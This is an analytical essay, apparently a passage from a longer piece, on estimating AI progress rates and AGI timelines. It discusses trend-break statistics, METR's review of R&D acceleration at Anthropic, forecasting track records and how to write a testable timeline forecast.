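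A single straight line can hide a change of pace. To look for one, an analyst can fit two lines that meet at a chosen date, called a break, and try different dates until the squared errors are as small as possible. The broken line will always fit at least as well as the straight one, since its two parts are free to have the same slope. It therefore needs a penalty for its extra freedom. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, on which lower is better:

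BIC = *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + *k* ln(*n*)

Here *n* is the number of models, RSS is the sum of the squared errors, and *k* is the number of values estimated from the data. A straight line has two such values, its level and its slope, and a broken line adds a second slope and the date of the break.

Suppose a straight line through 12 models has an RSS of 20, which gives a BIC of 11.1. If adding a break reduces the RSS to 8, the BIC falls to 5.1, and the analyst should include the break. If it reduces the RSS only to 14, the BIC rises to 11.8, and the analyst should keep the straight line even though the break reduces the squared error by 30%.

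The choice of break date can greatly change the estimated acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports estimates that Anthropic made with the AECI, its own version of the ECI. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With a break at Opus 4.6, the next model, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

The larger figure depends almost entirely on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it two months after Opus 4.6, and it scored about 8 points higher. Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, scored only about one point above the old trend. A trend line fitted only to record-setting models excludes Opus 4.7 because Mythos Preview had already scored higher.

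Ho and colleagues simulated data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, and they could reliably detect the change within two to three months. It probably takes that long because the gap is small at first compared with the error in a single model's score, which can easily be two or three points. If the best score normally rises by 15 points a year, doubling the pace puts it 2.5 points above the old line after two months and 3.75 after three. A speed-up of 1.3 times would take ten months to open the same gap of 3.75 points. Ho and colleagues assumed one sharp break, and they note that a real acceleration might be gradual.

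Another test is to see how well each curve predicts data it wasn't fitted to. A curve that fits a few scores that were high by chance too closely will usually predict badly. Epoch AI tested eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the error of the curve's predictions for the next six months. Then it added one more model and repeated the process.

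Three of Epoch AI's four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, described each of the three best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that steepen over time also predicted well, so the data show that progress sped up but not how fast it is now.

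A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Similarly, a list of record scores can show a break when a company on a steep trend line overtakes one on a shallower line, even if neither company has sped up.

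### The public rate since 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with about 8 before, an increase of about 90%. Ho and colleagues fitted a single line to the record-setting models up to GPT-5 and got 0.55 of their units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points (11 to 16). This is lower than Epoch AI's 15 partly because a single line averages the slower early period with the faster later one.

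The public rate has hardly changed since then. Epoch AI's data up to 1 September 2026 show a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra, released two days later, scores 16 points more than GPT-5, which came out almost 13 months earlier. That is 15 points a year or, at roughly five points per doubling of the time horizon, three doublings a year (one every 122 days).

The public index shows a clear acceleration in 2024 and no obvious one since. Internal Anthropic data suggest that another began in October 2025.

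### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, describes what METR's staff found when they examined Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic showed them test scores, measures of training computation and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR's staff also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

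The test scores included results from models that the public had never used. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, between August and September, and between September and October, respectively.

METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's more cautious overall judgement is that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

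Including the unreleased models raised METR's estimate of the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted evidence, and those conclusions did depend on it. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

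Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders still can't check the calculation.

The figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year. In August the company said publicly that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who presented an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on the study, METR got 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they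 had already crossed the threshold. The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so test scores alone can't show whether the true value is above or below two. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed the threshold.

### Why the public series can look steady

Timing is part of the explanation. If a company finishes a much better model in September and keeps it private, its own chart rises in September but the public chart doesn't. The blogger behind thezvi concedes that public models alone could support one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend, but argues that the internal models rule this out. METR's later update by Kinniment and colleagues can't settle the question because it covers only public models.

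The two series also cover different models, since the public rate describes the best model from any company, while METR compared Anthropic's models with the company's earlier ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the ECI in June 2024 and Claude Fable 5 led it in June 2026, so Anthropic's best score and the industry's best score both rose 32.5 points over those two years. Anthropic fell behind in between, and in April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 was almost six points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Fable 5 then scored 6.5 points more than Opus 4.7 but raised the record by less than one point.

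A company that falls behind and then catches up will seem to accelerate even if the industry as a whole moves at a constant pace. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's speed-up does look smaller when compared with other companies' models, and that METR gives catching up as one possible reason. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced that it was right.

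The philosopher Toby Ord raised another objection, which Rodriguez calls the best she has seen. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs tend to produce a one-off jump. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and one very large model adds 9 more. That year's gain is 1.6 times the usual, even though the pace was the same before and after the jump. After allowing for a jump at Mythos, Ord finds that the remaining progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before. His figure is just below METR's interval for the index but within METR's broader range of 1.3 to 3.

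METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks, and with certain models left out. Nearly every version gave a figure of about two. These checks protect against one odd test or model, but they don't show whether Mythos is better described as a jump or as part of a steeper line. More releases will make that clearer. If Ord is right, later models should fall on a line that rises about 1.4 times as fast as the old one.

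Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that test scores were the only part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic hadn't redacted, and weren't the main reason for its conclusion. This is a reason to trust METR more than the published chart alone would justify, especially since its team reportedly hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. But outsiders can't give much weight to evidence they can't see or test.

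### Whether ability rose faster too

Anthropic's scores rose faster on nearly any reading of the data, but its models' abilities may not have improved faster. Even if the scores are accurate, equal gains on an index may not be equal gains in ability. METR also suggests that Anthropic's models may once have been less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models. If Anthropic has since closed that gap, some of the faster rise came from better tuning to the benchmarks.

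One of Epoch AI's four measures, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, which is a reason for caution. A single straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in training. The other three measures cover mostly programming and mathematics, which are easier to train for because software can check the answers. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real change in the trend.

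Anthropic's index also emphasizes tasks that are easy to check, and METR is less sure that progress has doubled on broader, less clearly defined work. But METR also found signs that the index sometimes understates practical gains. For example, scores on mathematics tests haven't started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

### Whether AI caused the rise

METR's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up. If this means 80% of the extra speed, AI accounts for 0.72 of the additional 0.9, and progress without it would still be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also says other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

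METR is confident that computing power doesn't explain why progress sped up, because the amount Anthropic uses for training kept growing no faster than before. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that they could have sustained it for a year. The acceleration also began at about the time when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which is consistent with Claude having contributed to it. But in a fast-growing company, many other changes could have happened at about the same time.

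Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and seldom makes important contributions on its own. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. People are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help, and a programmer who finishes 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to run.

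Output is somewhat better evidence than opinion. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher. A standard formula from economics shows how eight times the code might produce a much smaller gain:

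research output = code^*s* × other work^(1−*s*)

Here *s* is the importance of code in the research. If other work stays constant, eight times as much code gives 2.8 times the output when *s* is a half, and twice the output when *s* is a third. Kwa assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs to do the same job. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

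The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a competing explanation, that much of the rise came from spending and other inputs. For example, if running three times as many experiments by itself makes a company's progress 1.5 times as fast, and its total speed-up is 1.9 times, AI assistance accounts for a factor of only 1.9/1.5, or about 1.27. METR's finding about training computation doesn't rule out this explanation, because money also pays for researchers, data and experiments. To settle the question, economists would need to know how much each of these inputs grew at Anthropic and how strongly each affects progress. METR saw data on many of them, but the public version omits most of the useful evidence.

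The two explanations also overlap. When Anthropic pays to run thousands of copies of Claude on research tasks, an analyst could correctly count this as either spending or AI assistance, so the share credited to AI depends partly on that choice.

The ECI began rising faster in 2024. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Matheus Popst points out that this was at least 18 months before, in his view, AI coding tools began to help researchers at the labs. He suspects that companies were expanding new and expensive training methods from a very low base, which would give a temporary boost. If the ECI's pace could nearly double in 2024 without AI helping with the research, a second doubling at one company can't by itself show that AI was the cause.

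A controlled trial would be more convincing. Anthropic could randomly split similar research projects into two groups, allow AI assistance in only one, and compare how much each group improves a model. But that would slow down half of the projects while the company is racing its competitors. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of its pace. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says "it's hard to say exactly how much".

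## Estimating how close AGI is

To estimate a date for AGI from a rate of progress, a forecaster also has to choose a threshold, the value on her scale at which she expects AGI, and explain why a system above it would be AGI. She then needs a reason to expect the trend to continue until that point. Two forecasters who agree on the rate can still give dates ten years apart because they disagree about the threshold or how long the trend will last.

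### Choosing a threshold

Many forecasters use METR's time horizon. According to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article the careers organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, the best models had an 80% horizon of about three hours that September. Time horizons have doubled about every four months since 2024, compared with every seven months before that. The table projects growth from three hours at both rates, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

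| Threshold for the 80% horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | August 2028 | February 2030 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | October 2029 | March 2032 |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | May 2030 | February 2033 |

The highest threshold is 36 times the lowest, but it comes only 21 months later at the faster rate, compared with three years later at the slower rate. The choice of threshold therefore matters more if progress is slow.

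Forecasters also change their thresholds. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tries to predict when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. He also cut the time horizon he requires from three years to one. This removes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings, which would take about six months at the faster rate.

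By this arithmetic, about a third of his 18-month shift came from lowering the time horizon required of an automated coder, not from faster progress. The split is approximate because the AI Futures Project uses the required horizon to set how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder needs, rather than simply extending a trend line. Lowering a threshold can be reasonable, for instance if current models prove more useful than expected from their horizons. But anyone who saw only the new date could mistake this part of the shift for evidence of faster progress.

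An automated coder replaces people in only one occupation, so it is not AGI either. According to 80,000 Hours, the group expects that one to three years after automated coders arrive, AI will be better than human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. METR's data can't confirm that interval, which depends largely on how much automated coders would speed up the rest of AI research.

Other scales have the same problem. The 80,000 Hours article also extrapolates the revenue of frontier AI companies, which is about $100 billion a year and has more than tripled annually. It suggests that systems earning $10 trillion a year would be close to AGI, and revenue would reach that level by the end of 2030 if it tripled each year. The author calls the $10 trillion threshold an order-of-magnitude guess. A threshold of $1 trillion would move the date to late 2028, and one of $100 trillion would move it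 to early 2033.

### What could bend the trend

The best reason to expect a trend to continue is that its causes will continue. 80,000 Hours reports that the computing power available for AI is tripling each year and argues that this can go on until at least 2028. After that, chips may run short. AI already uses about half of the most advanced chip production, so its supply can't keep growing for long by taking capacity from mobile phones. One company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines that the leading factories need, and it might be able to support only 20% more chips a year from 2029. If each chip improves by 30% a year, total computing power would then grow by 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56).

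The article estimates that if a chip shortage starts in 2029, progress that used to take two years would take three to five. If the 80% horizon doubles every four months until the end of 2028, reaching about 350 hours, and every six to ten months after that, it would reach one year of work between April 2030 and early 2031, instead of October 2029. The shortage would therefore delay a one-year threshold only modestly, but it would matter much more to someone who thinks AGI needs many more doublings.

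The trend could also steepen. Researchers have found a major new way to improve models every year or two, such as training them to reason, and a company might automate enough of its own research to make several years of progress in one. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI may already be speeding up research there, but doesn't show that the effect will keep growing.

### Estimates that use no test scores

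In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what someone should believe about AGI if they knew only how much effort had gone into building it and that nobody had succeeded. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

He started from Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula for estimating the chance of an event from past successes and failures. If each year since the field began in 1956 counts as one attempt, there had been 64 failures by 2020. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But it also implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year, which is absurd.

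Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a much smaller chance, 1/*X*. In the simplest version of his model, after *n* years of failure,

chance of AGI in the next *m* years = *m* / (*X* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule sets *X* = 2, which gives a 16/81 chance of AGI by 2036, or about 20%. Davidson preferred an *X* between 100 and 1,000, based partly on how often scientists succeed at building other ambitious but feasible technologies. With *X* = 300, the chance is 16/379, or about 4%.

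Measuring attempts by research effort or computing power instead of years raises the estimate, because both were growing fast, so the model counts more attempts in the same period.

| What counts as an attempt | Central estimate of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% |
| A fixed percentage increase in total research effort | 8% |
| A fixed percentage increase in computing power | 15% |

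Davidson weighted these versions, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

He deliberately left out what AI systems can do, so if nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, the calendar version of his estimate for 2036 will fall from 4% to under 3%, even though models have improved enormously since 2020. He intended the estimate as a starting point to combine with other evidence. It also counters the common sceptical argument that decades of failure make AGI soon very unlikely. In his model, a chance below about 5% by 2036 results mainly from assuming in 1956 that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

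Another approach is to list the abilities that an AGI needs and current systems lack. Such lists often include continual learning (improving on the job and retaining what was learned), learning from a few examples, planning tasks that have subtasks, and high reliability. Some people who use this method decline to give a date because nobody can predict when a scientific breakthrough will happen.

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written at the start of 2025, Steve Newman counted one major breakthrough, training models to reason, in the roughly two years between GPT-4 and o3. He thought AGI needed at least several more, so he expected it to take at least twice as long again. Even in his fast scenario, he found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without several lucky developments.

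A list of missing abilities shows weaknesses that a rising average can hide, such as GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage. But it treats each ability as present or absent, so it leaves out evidence that a weak ability is improving. People who write such lists have also misjudged which abilities need a breakthrough. 80,000 Hours recalls that in 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no text could teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within a few months, GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this fairly consistently, and GPT-4 later answered it easily.

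### How past forecasts have done

Forecasts of benchmark scores have often been too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition problems. Both AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, underestimated progress. The superforecasters made the largest errors, and their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when the AI experts had improved.

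More recent forecasts have also tended to underestimate progress. In August 2025, the 80,000 Hours article predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models had saturated the benchmark by September 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also seems to have been too cautious. In a 2025 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. One success wouldn't refute a forecast of 30%, but the institute said in 2026 that recent scores suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

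Forecasts of AGI are much harder to grade, because nobody knows yet when it will arrive. In the spring of 2026, the institute's median expert expected AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The panel's record of underestimating benchmark scores doesn't necessarily mean that these dates are too late. An expert may choose 2050 because she thinks benchmarks leave out most of what professionals do, and she could be right about that work even if she underestimated the scores.

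Forecasting benchmarks and forecasting AGI take different skills. Someone who predicts next year's FrontierMath score mainly needs to know how fast models are improving and how hard the questions are, and she can learn from the result and try again. To predict AGI, she also has to judge how much of human work such tests represent, and there are no results yet that she can use to check that judgment.

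On Metaculus, the forecast date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, even though test scores rose sharply. It went from April 2027, then 20 months away, to August 2028, 25 months away. The question's four tests include an old Atari game, and AI companies have little reason to attempt some of them. Better mathematics scores don't make an attempt happen sooner, and each month without one probably pushes the forecast back. For the harder "first general AI system" question, the July forecast was October 2032, slightly earlier than the 2033 that Sarma and colleagues reported at the start of the year.

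The best-known scenario of rapid progress is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes how AI might automate AI research and then improve very quickly. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the co-authors, says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Sarma and colleagues report that by late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. A few months later, he moved his date for the automated coder 18 months earlier.

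He has revised his date in both directions, which is a good sign, because a forecaster who always revises the same way should have anticipated some of the change. But he is a careful forecaster, and his date still moved by years within about a year, so nobody should treat such a date as accurate to within a year or two.

Surveys of AI researchers can be even less stable. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. In the later survey, the median for the "full automation of labor" was 2116, although the two milestones sound similar. Sarma and colleagues also cite an analysis of 95 older predictions, in which experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed.

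They nevertheless consider the general shift towards earlier dates a robust signal, because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They give specific dates their lowest rating. Both judgements seem right, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because many of these forecasters read the same charts and know one another. Sarma and colleagues warn that shared networks and incentives can lead forecasters to make the same errors.

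### The case that AGI is near

The case for AGI around 2030 starts with the fact that time horizons, revenue and the Epoch Capabilities Index have all risen quickly. Progress continued even when enlarging models began to give smaller gains, because companies had started training them to reason. If METR's time-horizon trend continues, models will be able to do tasks that take people a month in 2028. 80,000 Hours argues that such a model might be nearly as productive as a human machine-learning engineer, and a company could run millions of copies.

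AI is also best at coding and mathematics, which are central to AI research. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI tools have made programmers at AI companies about twice as productive, and that they will be 20 times as productive in 2028 if the trend continues. According to 80,000 Hours, the project's model implies that a twentyfold gain would noticeably speed up overall AI progress. Better AI would then help build its successors, and abilities that are still weak might improve quickly too.

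80,000 Hours points out that METR found similar rates of progress on its messier tasks and in the other domains it measured. This weakens the usual objection that real work is messier than METR's tasks. If the time horizon for messy work is always a tenth of the one for tidy work, it lags by only 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the faster rate.

Several weaknesses that sceptics relied on have also disappeared. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, written when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was new, cited the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 as an example of tasks that people could often do in minutes and models almost never could. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 95% on them.

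### The case that the trends don't show this

Sceptics can accept all these scores, and even expect AI to become superhuman at coding and mathematics, but still doubt that AGI is close. Training works best where software can check the answers, whereas it may take years to find out whether a business strategy was good. Progress could be much slower on work that is hard to check in this way, which makes up a large part of most professional jobs.

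METR's data can't rule this out, because even its messier tasks are tidy. Second Thoughts reports that the tasks averaged 3.2 on METR's 16-point messiness scale and that none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Similar progress on tasks that score 2 and 7 is weak evidence about progress on tasks that score 12.

According to OpenAI's figures for its own agents, their 50% horizon grew much faster than their 80% horizon between March and October 2026. At those rates, the 50% horizon would reach one year of work in about 2030 and the 80% horizon in about 2051. Neither date is a serious forecast, since each comes from two rough estimates seven months apart. But an employer who needs reliable work has more reason to care about the 80% horizon.

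Automating part of a job brings limited gains if people still have to do the messy rest. Suppose a software engineer spends half her time coding and AI makes that half ten times as fast. Her work now takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 55% as long, so she is only 1.8 times as productive. 80,000 Hours sets out this case, although its author leans the other way. It adds that AI revenue would stop growing once AI had taken over the easily checked tasks, which would slow investment in better models and therefore progress.

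The two sides disagree most about whether AI's performance on messy work trails its performance on tidy work by a fixed gap or a growing one. A fixed gap would delay AGI by a year or two, and a growing one could delay it by decades. The evidence for rapid progress in software and mathematics is much stronger than the evidence for either answer about other work, so an estimate has to cover both possibilities. Assuming no major pause, the 80,000 Hours article gives roughly a 40% chance to AI having transformative effects within the next few years, 30% to a slower route that arrives before 2036, and 30% to everything else. It adds that these numbers can move by 25 percentage points "depending on the day".

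### A model statement

An estimate is most useful if other people can see what it depends on and what would prove it wrong. Newman listed in advance what he would expect to see if AGI was only a few years away: superhuman scores on tests like FrontierMath, widespread use of AI agents, and about one major breakthrough a year, preferably including one in continual learning. By late 2026, models had achieved those scores and coding agents had become very useful, but researchers were still working on continual learning. The evidence is therefore mixed, but because Newman made his list beforehand, he could not have chosen the tests to fit the results.

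The example below is one way to write such a statement.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | One AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Data | METR's 80% time horizon for public models, about three hours in September 2026, with a doubling time of four to seven months |
| Threshold | One year of work (2,000 hours) on METR's tasks, then one to three more years for other occupations |
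| Range | 50% between October 2030 and March 2035, 15% earlier, 35% later or never |
| Result that would change it | An 80% horizon in September 2027 above 24 hours (earlier) or below 10 hours (later) |

The range is based on the dates for a one-year threshold, October 2029 and March 2032. Adding one year to the first and three years to the second gives October 2030 and March 2035. The percentages are a judgement. The 15% allows for AI speeding up its own development, and the 35% allows for slower progress at messy work, a shortage of chips or a deliberate pause.

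The same doubling times give a range to test in September 2027. If the 80% horizon doubles every four months, it will grow from three hours to 24 hours in a year, and if it doubles every seven months, it will grow to about ten hours. A result outside this range would mean the assumed rate was wrong.

The weakest part of the statement is the extra one to three years for other occupations, which METR's tasks can't test. Success rates on companies' own work are a better check. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If that rate has barely changed a year later while METR's horizon has grown eightfold, one to three years is probably too short, unless OpenAI's staff have started giving the agents harder tasks. A model that learned a job over several months and kept what it learned would be a reason to shorten that estimate.

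Someone who thinks the other occupations will take ten more years can change that one entry and get a range of October 2039 to March 2042. The two forecasters would then know that they agree about METR's trend but disagree about how quickly success in software will spread to other work.
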